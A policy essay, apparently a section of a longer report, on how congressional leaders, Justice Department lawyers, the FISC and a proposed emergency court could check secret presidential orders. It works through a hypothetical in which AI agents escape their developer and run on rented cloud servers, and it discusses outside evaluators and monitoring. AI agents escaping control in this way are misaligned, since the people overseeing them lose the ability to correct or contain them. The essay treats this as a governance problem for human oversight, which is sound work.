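Better tests would not solve this problem soon. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings in which researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testers move from one model to several agents working together. Escaped agents running in several American clouds would be operating in conditions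 very different from those of a controlled test.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 10% of emergency briefings are pretexts, and the leaders become suspicious at 30% of the pretexts and 20% of the real emergencies. Suppose also that independent evaluators, who can look at the logs, raise an alarm at 80% of the pretexts and 5% of the real emergencies.

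| Out of 1,000 briefings | Leaders alone | Leaders with evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Pretexts that raise an alarm | 30 | 80 |
| Pretexts that raise none | 70 | 20 |
| Real emergencies that raise an alarm | 180 | 45 |
| Real emergencies that raise none | 720 | 855 |
| Chance of a pretext if nobody raises an alarm | About 9% | About 2% |
| Chance of a pretext if somebody does | About 14% | 64% |

When the leaders judge alone, 790 briefings pass without an alarm, and 70 of those, or about 9%, are pretexts. The chance of a pretext was 10% before the briefing, so the public would learn almost nothing from hearing that eight leaders had listened and not objected. With evaluators, 875 briefings pass without an alarm, and 20 of those, or about 2%, are pretexts.

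The accuracy of the alarms matters at least as much, because a private objection is the only thing a leader can use that night. Only one in seven of the leaders' alarms would be right, so a president could reasonably dismiss their objections. Nearly two in three of the evaluators' alarms would be right, which would make an objection based on them much harder to dismiss.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of pretexts. If half of all briefings were pretexts, a briefing that raised no alarm among the evaluators would still have about a 17% chance of being one. The 80% detection rate is also optimistic for the first night. METR and Redwood Research took weeks to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who saw only the signed page given to the leaders would probably do little better than the leaders.

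### Judging only motive and proportion

Some legislators might reply that they don't need engineers, because their job is to judge whether the president's motive is proper and the response is proportionate to the danger. Politicians are good at such judgments. In 1988 the Senate intelligence committee objected to the finding on Manuel Noriega because it might lead to his death, a risk senators could see without technical advice.

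This reply works for only half of the cut-off case. A leader can fairly easily see that nobody close to the president gains if some rented servers go offline for a few days, but it is harder to judge whether the shutdown is proportionate. Suppose it will also disable a hospital's appointment system. That harm may be justified if the agents are about to attack the electricity grid, but not if they are using stolen accounts to buy more computing time. The leader therefore needs to know how dangerous the agents are, which is the technical question the reply was meant to avoid.

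In the pretext case, motive is the most useful thing to examine, and an experienced politician may see it faster than an engineer would. The leader may know that the president favours a competing company, and can ask who will run the developer's model next month. But suspicion alone cannot settle the matter, because a president can dislike a company whose agents really have escaped. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the administration had been quarrelling with the company for months, but someone had also found a way around the model's safeguards. Leaders from the president's own party may also be slow to suspect him, whereas evidence that no agents were on the servers should persuade both parties.

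### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that included a weaker pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

A team from METR had begun to receive this access at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

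Embedded evaluators could be valuable to a congressional leader because they would already know the developer's systems when an emergency began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo sells such work and wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports its argument, since the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An evaluator who had watched the agents in training might tell a leader within an hour what someone new to the systems would need days to find out.

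Evaluators embedded in AI companies don't currently work for Congress. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine and to have full editorial control over their findings.

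In June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any METR conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR said it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A law on AI emergencies could give the eight leaders a short list of evaluators who already have security clearances and can advise them by phone the night they are notified. The law should let the evaluators see the logs themselves and tell the leaders what they had no time to check. It should also exclude anyone who takes money from the target or one of its competitors, though this might rule out the evaluators who know the target best. Congress would struggle to protect the list from the president, because the executive branch grants security clearances and courts rarely question its decision to revoke one.

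Clearances may matter less than they seem to, because much of the evidence in a domestic AI emergency belongs to companies and is not classified. An evaluator inside the developer could check whether any of its agents were missing without access to classified information. In the cut-off case, the president loses little by letting a leader call that evaluator, since the developer should hear of the escape anyway. In the pretext case, the evaluator would find that no agents had escaped.

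## Secret legal opinions as a check inside the executive

Government lawyers usually decide whether a secret order is legal before anyone in Congress hears of it. The most important of them work in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Unlike the eight leaders, they can often stop an order, because agencies rarely do what the office has called unlawful.

### Why agencies follow the office

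The attorney general has had a duty to give the president legal advice since 1789, and has left almost all opinion-writing to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) or its predecessor since 1933. Nogueira (2019), in *Freedom of Information Act Request*, quotes a former cabinet secretary who called OLC the "Supreme Court of the executive branch". Its formal opinions stand until the office withdraws them, a court rules otherwise, or, rarely, the president or attorney general overrules them.

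In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, Watzel (2026), a senior OLC lawyer, attributes this obedience to "custom and practice". He adds that an agency still chooses whether to do what OLC has said it may do. OLC can therefore block a policy but cannot require one.

Agencies also follow OLC opinions because the opinions protect the people who rely on them. An official who did what OLC called lawful can argue in court that the government misled him about the law, and the prosecutor would work for the department that gave the advice. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute CIA interrogators who had followed the department's guidance in good faith. Jack Goldsmith, who ran OLC in 2003 and 2004, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* that the office could hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards". This protection does not bind foreign courts, and it should not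 help an official who knew the facts behind the opinion were false.

### How a draft finding reaches the lawyers

CIA lawyers review a draft finding first. It then goes to the National Security Council (NSC), whose legal adviser usually gathers lawyers from the departments of Justice, State and Defense and from the intelligence agencies. They check whether any statute forbids the operation and whether the text meets the five conditions. Under a standing executive order, the council must send the president its recommendation and any dissents.

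OLC may write an opinion if the legal question is new or difficult, but the covert action statute does not require one. Before the 2011 bin Laden raid, four lawyers from the White House, the CIA and the military settled the legal questions among themselves. According to the New York Times, Holder learned of the plan only shortly before the raid.

A president can also ask for the office's view and reject it. In 2011 President Obama kept American forces in the air war over Libya beyond a 60-day legal limit, against OLC's advice, because he preferred the view of lawyers in the White House and the State Department.

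### The lawyers who refused

The best evidence that OLC can restrain a president comes from Goldsmith's nine months in charge. When he arrived in October 2003, opinions by John Yoo, a former deputy in the office, supported the NSA's warrantless surveillance and the harsh interrogation of prisoners. Goldsmith and his colleague Patrick Philbin reviewed the surveillance and concluded that the law could not support one part of it, the bulk collection of data about internet messages.

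James Comey, acting attorney general while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to certify the programme. On 10 March 2004 two of President Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature instead, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day with only his own counsel's signature. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Bush gave way after talking to Comey and Mueller on 12 March. The bulk collection stopped that month but resumed in July with a court's approval.

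Years of briefings to congressional leaders had produced no visible change in the programme, but the lawyers forced one within days. They had studied how the programme worked, the White House wanted their signature, and a mass resignation in an election year would have been hard to explain.

Goldsmith also withdrew two opinions on interrogation. In December 2003 he told the Pentagon to stop relying on one about military prisoners. In June 2004, days after the Washington Post published a broader opinion from August 2002, he withdrew that opinion and resigned. He later explained that resigning at the same time made it harder for the White House to reverse him. But he left in place a separate opinion that approved specific CIA techniques, including waterboarding, and his successors approved them again in 2005.

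### The lawyers who agreed

Goldsmith had to withdraw those opinions because his own office had written them. Bush authorised the NSA surveillance in October 2001, and Yoo completed his main opinion on it on 2 November. Yoo's superior was not cleared to know about the programme, and the White House would not let the NSA's lawyers read the Justice Department's analysis of it.

The inspectors general who reviewed the programme in 2009 noted that Yoo had not discussed *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case that lawyers normally start with on questions of presidential power. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on one lawyer, without the office's usual review, had contributed to an analysis that was "at a minimum" factually flawed.

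The August 2002 opinion that Goldsmith withdrew interpreted the criminal ban on torture to cover physical pain only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The companion opinion approved techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, a CIA prisoner, based on facts the agency had supplied. It warned that the advice might not apply if those facts changed.

The Senate intelligence committee's 2014 study found that the CIA had given the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel inaccurate information about Abu Zubaydah's position in al-Qaeda and about whether his interrogators believed he was withholding information about planned attacks. It also found that the department had not checked what the agency told it.

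A court would have heard from someone with a reason to find these errors. OLC's client asks the question, supplies the facts and benefits from a favourable answer.

Watzel defends the secrecy by arguing that officials who expect publication might ask for vaguer oral advice or not ask at all. That is a serious risk, and either choice would leave less of a record to examine later. But his argument concerns disclosure outside the executive branch, so it does not explain why the NSA's own lawyers, who were well placed to notice a factual mistake in Yoo's opinion, could not read it.

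### Three opinions on the use of force

| | Killing of Anwar al-Awlaki | Strikes on alleged drug boats | Venezuela raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the opinion | 16 July 2010 | 5 September 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| Date of the action | 30 September 2011 | From 2 September 2025 | 3 January 2026 |
| When members of Congress could read it | February 2013 | Mid-November 2025 | By 13 January 2026 |
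| What the public has | A redacted text since June 2014 | Nothing | A heavily redacted text since 13 January 2026 |

#### Anwar al-Awlaki

David Barron, then the acting head of OLC, concluded that the government could lawfully kill al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. OLC finished the opinion more than a year before the drone strike, so its reasoning could at least have affected the decision.

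In 2014 a federal appeals court ordered the government to release the opinion because officials had already defended the strikes' legality in public, according to Truthout's *Court Orders Release of Justice Department Memo Justifying Drone Strike*. Senators also had leverage because Obama had nominated Barron as a judge. The administration gave them the text on the eve of the confirmation vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own*.

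#### The boat strikes

President Trump authorised military force against the drug groups on 25 July 2025, and on 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes. OLC finished its written opinion three days after the first strike. Watzel says the office had given its advice several weeks earlier, at a meeting attended by lawyers from the White House, the NSC and three other agencies. If so, the lawyers advised before the strike but finished writing down their full reasoning when they could have known its outcome.

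That strike was controversial from the start. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly* reports that a second missile killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The Intercept (2025), citing three government officials, reports that the opinion was meant to protect service members from prosecution.

The administration let members of Congress and their staff read the opinion in mid-November 2025, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. One senator thought it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". By the end of September 2026, the military had killed at least 234 people in 70 strikes, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*.

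#### The Venezuela raid

The Venezuela opinion came eleven days before the raid. It runs to 22 pages and answers a request from the NSC's legal adviser, according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). It concludes that the operation would not amount to war in the constitutional sense, so the president did not need Congress to authorise it.

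Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* argues that OLC avoided deciding whether the raid was a war. Earlier opinions had decided that question for other operations, while this one says that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid was not a war. The article strongly criticizes the raid, but the passages it quotes support this reading.

In those passages, the lawyers also recorded facts that hurt their client's case. They noted that the intelligence agencies had trouble corroborating reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking, and that commanders had not described him as an imminent threat to American forces. This is some evidence for Watzel's claim that confidentiality encourages candour, although the doubts did not change the lawyers' conclusion.

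The lawyers also asked what would happen if many Americans died or if Venezuela fell into disorder. Officials assured them there was no contingency plan for either, and the opinion treated this as a reason to think the raid would not become a war. Just Security points out that this reasoning rewards officials for not planning. In the cut-off case, it could reward them for not finding out which hospitals use the servers.

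### What the intelligence committees can ask for

Since 2010 the covert action statute has required agencies to give the intelligence committees, on request, information about the "legal basis" of a covert action. A parallel provision covers other intelligence activities. Neither provision explicitly requires agencies to share the OLC opinion itself, so an administration can offer a summary or a briefing instead. The al-Awlaki opinion existed when the 2010 requirement became law, but the committees still waited more than two years to read it.

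The boat strikes produced a similar argument. In July 2026 Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, asked why the Justice Department would not show him its opinion on the strikes, even in a classified setting. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, replied that the head of OLC had explained it to senators several times, according to a transcript in a court letter from the ACLU (2026). Senators can ask questions when the head of OLC explains the opinion, but he decides which parts to describe.

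The 2010 amendment would probably not apply to the order in the cut-off case, because a Commerce Department order to a cloud company is neither a covert action nor an intelligence activity. The committees would then have no statutory right to be told the order's legal basis.

### Lawsuits and bills

OLC has published only a fraction of its formal opinions. Most people who want to read an unpublished one have to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government usually argues that the opinion is confidential legal advice. Courts sometimes reject that argument if an agency has adopted the opinion as its "working law", meaning the rules it applies. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold an opinion on FBI access to phone records, because OLC had only advised the FBI and the FBI had not adopted the opinion's reasoning.

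The boat-strike lawsuit has gone further. In *Opinion & Order*, Engelmayer (2026), the federal judge in New York hearing the case, recounts his 30 September finding that the government had treated the legal opinion as its working law. That finding defeated its claims based on attorney-client confidentiality and internal deliberation.

It did not defeat the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice to the president and his close advisers. The government can lose this privilege if it circulates the advice more widely for other purposes, so Engelmayer ordered the government to list who had read the opinion, when and why. The government asked him to withdraw the order. He refused on 27 October and gave the government fourteen days to provide the information in confidence, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026).

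The judge was still considering the claim of presidential privilege in early December, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. The Justice Department was using the same privilege to withhold its advice that Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. If the claim succeeds, a president could make an opinion on an AI emergency much harder to obtain by having the White House, rather than the agency that will carry out the order, ask for it.

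Congress has considered making disclosure routine. In 2008 Senator Russ Feingold proposed that the attorney general report to Congress whenever OLC concluded that the executive could disregard a statute. In 2022 Senator Tammy Duckworth proposed publishing most OLC opinions. Neither bill became law, and in May 2026 Watzel still described publication as discretionary.

Senators may have more success using nominations to obtain opinions. Trump has nominated Elliot Gaiser, who runs OLC, as a federal judge, and Talking Points Memo suggests that senators could demand the boat opinion in return for a vote. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, blocked a committee vote on 18 November for other reasons, including Gaiser's limited trial experience. If the nomination is still pending in January, the new Democratic majority will have the same leverage Barron's critics had.

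### What the office has written that could affect AI companies

No published OLC opinion from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal directly with the government's powers over AI companies. The office may have written secret ones.

In the closest public opinion, dated 3 March 2026, OLC concluded that an order under the Defense Production Act can override state laws that stop an oil company from moving oil through pipelines in California. OLC also thought that courts probably cannot review the government's finding that such an order is necessary, according to Mondaq's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use Of The Defense Production Act*. Officials could cite this reasoning to defend a priority order to a cloud company.

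A week earlier the Pentagon had threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply its AI without the company's limits on military use. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quoted a lawyer who said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) excerpted Rozenshtein, who considered a demand to retrain the model without its safeguards more extreme than a demand to drop the contractual limits. The pipeline opinion does not settle whether the Act permits either demand.

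An August 2026 OLC opinion may matter more in the pretext case. It concluded that executive privilege may cover the president's confidential conversations with private advisers about official decisions, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Executive Privilege May Apply To Private Advisers*. If the president had discussed the shutdown with the head of the company he favours, his lawyers could use this opinion to resist a congressional demand for messages between the two, which might be the best evidence of his motive.

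### What OLC would know in the pretext case

In the pretext case, the White House would ask OLC whether the president may have the servers disconnected. For the boat opinion, NSC staff and other parts of the executive branch supplied the facts, and OLC attached a statement of those facts. If OLC got its facts the same way here, the president's own staff would provide much of the account the lawyers needed to test.

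| What officials tell OLC | Who would probably supply it | How the lawyers could discover that it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped agents are running on these servers | NSC staff, perhaps citing the FBI | By having an independent engineer read the logs |
| The developer cannot stop them | NSC staff | By calling the developer, if officials allow it |
| A foreign government controls the agents | The intelligence agencies | By reading the reports behind the claim |
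| The president only wants to contain the danger | White House lawyers | Probably not at all that night |

The lawyers would have their best chance of catching an error in the third claim. The Venezuela opinion shows that they can notice when a conclusion goes beyond the intelligence reports. They are much less likely to notice that a story about server activity is false if it is consistent, and nobody else in the discussion would be arguing for the developer.

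The Justice Department has other sources of information. In November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force that includes the FBI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. An FBI engineer who had seen the logs could contradict the White House. But the attorney general or his designees run the task force, and OLC would have to think to ask it. OLC would also have little time, whereas Goldsmith and Philbin spent months studying the NSA programme before they refused to support it.

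On the night itself, OLC would probably advise orally that the president may act if escaped agents are on the servers. By the time officials call the cloud companies, that advice could have lost its condition and become "the Justice Department has approved this".

If the story given to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) later proved false, the officials who invented it could not claim to have relied on the legal opinion in good faith. Officials who believed it could, so the opinion would mainly make it easier to recruit honest people to carry out an order based on a lie. OLC could reduce this risk by refusing to advise until a named official had vouched in writing for each important fact. That would take perhaps half an hour, and an FBI supervisor who had never seen the logs might decline to sign.

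## Approval by a secret court before the government acts

Officials who ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to approve surveillance swear to their facts before a judge, whereas those who consult the Office of Legal Counsel vouch for their facts to colleagues who also work for the president. If the judge refuses to approve the surveillance, it has no legal authority. The eight congressional leaders can only object to a covert action.

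Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its eleven judges from the ordinary federal trial courts, and they serve for up to seven years.

### From application to order

A request for a wiretap normally goes through these steps:

1. A federal officer, usually from the FBI, sets out the facts under oath, and the attorney general or a senior deputy approves the application.
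2. The government gives the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's staff lawyers ask questions, and the government often rewrites the draft.
3. A single judge decides after hearing only the government. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability, that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, each phone line or account in the application.
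4. The order includes "minimisation" rules, which limit how long agencies may keep information about Americans and with whom they may share it.
5. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal to a three-judge court and then to the Supreme Court. The target doesn't know about the case, so nobody appeals on the target's behalf if the judge agrees.

Since 2015 judges have also had to consider appointing an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance, when an application raises a new or significant legal question. In a January 2025 ruling released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), a judge appointed an amicus and then refused to let the FBI use a new surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor.

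In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance before the court does, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected.

A company that receives a court order has to help, and the law protects it from lawsuits for doing so. Officials who knowingly wiretap someone outside the statute commit a crime. These rules give companies and officials reasons to ask for a court order, though a president can still bypass the court, as Bush did in 2001.

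### How often the judges refuse

The Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two sets of figures for 2025. The courts' administrators count the drafts that the government submits:

| What happened to the draft | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge granted it unchanged | 157 | 61% |
| The judge modified it | 82 | 32% |
| The judge denied part of it | 15 | 6% |
| The judge denied all of it | 3 | 1% |
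| Total | 257 | 100% |

The department counts only final applications, after the government has dealt with the court's objections. By that count, the court approved all 250 applications that included electronic surveillance and modified only eight of them. Depending on the count used, the judges can accurately be said to approve every request or to change or refuse nearly two in five.

The Washington Times (2018) reported that judges denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in the roughly 40 years before. Part of the increase is probably because the 2017 count includes draft applications, which the older figure seems to leave out.

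A high approval rate could mean that judges defer too much, or that government lawyers drop weak requests because they expect a refusal. The number of modifications is also hard to interpret, because a judge rewriting an order counts the same as a judge shortening it by a week. Neither figure shows how often the sworn facts were wrong.

### When the government misinformed the court

In October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that the government had misdescribed part of the NSA's internet surveillance to the court. The agency was picking up bundles of unrelated messages along with the messages to, from or about foreign targets that the court knew about. The unrelated messages included tens of thousands a year between people inside the United States. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting a major programme.

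The judge found that the NSA's rules for handling these messages violated both the statute and the Constitution. The agency tightened the rules, and he approved the revised version the next month. He was able to force a change, but he learned of the problem only because the government reported it, after judges had been approving the collection for about three years.

The FISC process failed in the case of a single target, Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court approved the first application to wiretap him in October 2016 and later approved three renewals. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court about Page's past dealings with the CIA, which might have made some of his Russian contacts look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer later pleaded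 guilty to altering an email about those dealings.

The inspector general found no documents or testimony proving that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretap. The Justice Department later conceded that two of the four orders were invalid, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability to Use Notorious Spy* (2026).

The inspector general then checked 29 other FBI applications. The bureau could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all had apparent errors, although the department later considered very few of those errors important.

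The Page case is an argument against relying on a secret court, because four judges signed orders based on bad applications. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter that favours stricter warrant rules, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the inspector general could count the errors because officials had sworn to a written application. Both points seem right. The judges did not catch the errors in time to protect Page, but the written applications let the inspector general prove them later. The disputed March 2004 briefing of congressional leaders left no comparable record.

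### Section 702 after the 2026 renewal fight

The court has a less direct role under section 702, the 2008 law on collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. Usually once a year, a judge approves general rules for choosing targets and handling their messages, but not the individual targets. The 2024 review took 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with the targets, and the FBI can search those messages for a particular American without a warrant.

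Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a short extension 218 to 198, with nearly all Democrats opposed. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), they objected to Trump's choice for acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience.

The surveillance continued anyway, because the law allows it until the court's latest approval expires on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate still risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Jay Clayton, now the intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

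In the ruling that allows the programme to continue, the judge reportedly objected to filters that let analysts pick out an American's messages without the approvals and records that the law requires for a search. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing.

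Supporters of the programme point out that FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% of them followed the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) takes these figures from the staff of a government privacy board. Laperruque (2026) replies in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that officials did not log searches made with the filters, so audits and annual counts would have missed them. The department now treats use of one FBI filter as a search, but the earlier figures may still be too low.

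Jim Himes and Mark Warner, who are in line to chair the intelligence committees, want to renew section 702 before the new Congress meets. Himes warned that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and has long sought a warrant requirement (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

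Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate leaders took the first step towards a package that may include that bill, but they had not published its text, according to Richman (*Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

### Warrants to remove code from private computers

The FISC approves spying, not shutdowns. The nearest precedent for secret government action on private American computers comes from the ordinary criminal courts.

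In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and left malicious code that let them return. Many owners removed it, but hundreds did not. In April a federal judge in Texas issued a warrant that let the FBI copy the code as evidence and delete it from those servers without asking the owners first. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, and the FBI tried to notify every owner by email or through their internet providers.

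The FBI relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally approve searches only in their own district. A 2016 change lets one judge approve remote searches across the country if investigators are pursuing a hacking crime that damaged computers in at least five districts. An agent must swear to probable cause, and the judge limits what the FBI may do and for how long. The FBI can delay notice, but it must later make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant. Owners can ask a court to return property the government has taken.

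The FBI has used such warrants repeatedly since then. In an operation that ended in January 2025, it removed another piece of malicious code from more than 4,000 American computers.

A similar warrant might work in the cut-off case if the escaped agents had broken into other people's accounts. If they had rented every server with their developer's money, a hacking crime would be harder to identify. The Exchange owners also had no use for the code that the FBI deleted, whereas escaped agents may be running on the developer's most valuable model.

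A judge who hears only from the government can still impose conditions. Before approving an October 2026 search of Representative Ilhan Omar's home, a magistrate judge rejected the government's view of her privileges as a member of Congress. The government then agreed to let her claim those privileges at the start of the search. WFTV's *Records* describes the exchange, based on filings that another judge partly unsealed at the request of news organisations.

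### A court for AI emergencies

Congress could combine the two procedures by giving a few FISC judges power over secret orders to disconnect AI systems in the United States. Before signing an order, the judge would have to find:

- Probable cause to believe that the named servers hold AI agents outside their operator's control, or stolen model weights.
- A serious danger that officials cannot safely leave until the developer has had a hearing.
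- No less disruptive measure that would probably work that night.
- A specific reason why warning the developer or the public would defeat the action.

The order would last at most seven days and require the companies to preserve the logs. If officials copied the model, they could use the copy only to investigate the escape. This limit would be equivalent to the minimisation rules and would be the most important condition in the pretext case.

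A lawyer with a security clearance, assisted by an engineer, would argue the developer's side. Unlike an amicus, who advises the court, this lawyer would represent the absent developer and could appeal. The developer would take over from the lawyer as soon as secrecy was no longer necessary, and always within the seven days.

Having someone argue against the government can make a large difference. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* reports that an appeals court told a trial judge to narrow an order for journalists' records in a leak investigation after LinkedIn challenged it. The ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order* describes a terrorism case in which a judge who heard both sides ruled that the FBI's section 702 searches had violated the Constitution, although she let the evidence stand. But her ruling came about five years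 after an appeals court sent her the question.

An emergency court would have to be much faster. In *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court noted that some judges approve warrants by email in under 15 minutes, but those cases are usually simple. With a judge, an advocate and an engineer on call, a provisional ruling seems possible in two or three hours, with written reasons two days later.

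If no judge were available, the attorney general could act first, but he should have to apply to the court within 24 hours instead of seven days. The deadline should be shorter because, after a refusal, officials can destroy a recording of a phone call but can't give a company back the customers it lost while its servers were off.

### The objections, and the drone court debate

Congress considered a similar idea in 2013. After the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, several senators suggested that a court like the FISC should approve drone strikes on American citizens. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, supported having a panel of judges review such decisions. President Obama said a court would involve another branch of government but raise serious constitutional problems, and Congress never created one.

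#### No familiar legal standard

Judges have long experience deciding whether there is probable cause for a search, but not whether a person is dangerous enough to kill. Jeh Johnson, who had just left as the Pentagon's top lawyer, pointed out in a March 2013 speech that the danger from a target and the chance of capturing him can change constantly. The danger from escaped AI agents could change just as fast.

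Whether particular software is running on particular servers is a much more ordinary question, close to the one the Texas judge answered in 2021. A judge could require strong evidence that the software is there while deferring more to the president on how dangerous it is. This would expose a president who made up the agents, but might not expose one who exaggerated a minor fault.

James Robertson, a former FISC judge, objected that courts exist to settle disputes between parties, not to approve the executive's plans. Warrants are an old exception, but a shutdown may never lead to a prosecution. The hearing within seven days partly answers his objection because the developer, unlike a person killed by a drone, could then contest the order.

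#### Judges who are not engineers

Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, argued in 2013 that judges lacked the expertise to review drone strikes. He proposed a tribunal of security experts inside the executive branch, with lawyers arguing against each strike. The tribunal might make better-informed decisions, but its members would be the president's own appointees.

Bates's 2011 ruling suggests that a judge can follow a complicated technical programme if it is described accurately. The court had earlier approved collection based on inaccurate descriptions, which suggests that expertise is not much use without accurate information. An AI court would therefore need an engineer who could examine the logs directly.

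#### Legitimacy for a bad order

A judge who believes a false story does more damage than a congressional leader who does, because the judge's signature legally obliges the companies to obey the order, whereas the leader's silence gives it no legal force. Officials could also tell any leader who objected that a court had already approved the order.

Johnson expected judges on a court for drone strikes to grant nearly every application, because the government would prepare each one carefully, and he expected critics to then call the court a rubber stamp, as they did the FISC. Orders that expire quickly would limit the damage from a mistaken approval but wouldn't prevent the mistake. Requiring renewals is a weak safeguard when no one argues against the government, since the surveillance of Page was renewed three times.

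### The cut-off and pretext cases before a judge

In the cut-off case, the president decides to act at 9 p.m., and his lawyers phone the duty judge while other officials call the cloud companies. An FBI engineer swears that activity on the servers matches the developer's missing agents. The advocate asks why the companies can't simply block the agents' internet access. At 11:30 the judge orders the companies to block it, leave the machines running to preserve the evidence, and restore service after seven days unless the court extends the order.

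The companies would need about six hours anyway, so the hearing causes no delay. If the agents began to spread at ten, the attorney general could act at once and explain his decision to the judge the next day.

In the pretext case, someone has to swear that escaped agents are on the servers. The people who invented the story can lie under oath, which is a crime, or find an honest FBI agent who believes them and will swear to it. The advocate's engineer asks a cloud company for the logs and finds only the developer's normal work. The judge refuses to approve the action, so the companies have no duty to disconnect anything.

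If the officials had planted convincing evidence, the judge would probably sign. The developer would lose up to a week of business before it could show the court its own records. That could still be very costly, but much less so than staying offline until Congress investigated. The judge could also order officials to delete any copy of the model.

The president might therefore prefer to avoid the court. He could ask the cloud companies to voluntarily suspend the competitor, much as the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Congress could make this harder by protecting companies from their customers' lawsuits only if they had a court order. The companies' lawyers would then have their own reason to insist on an order before cutting off a customer.

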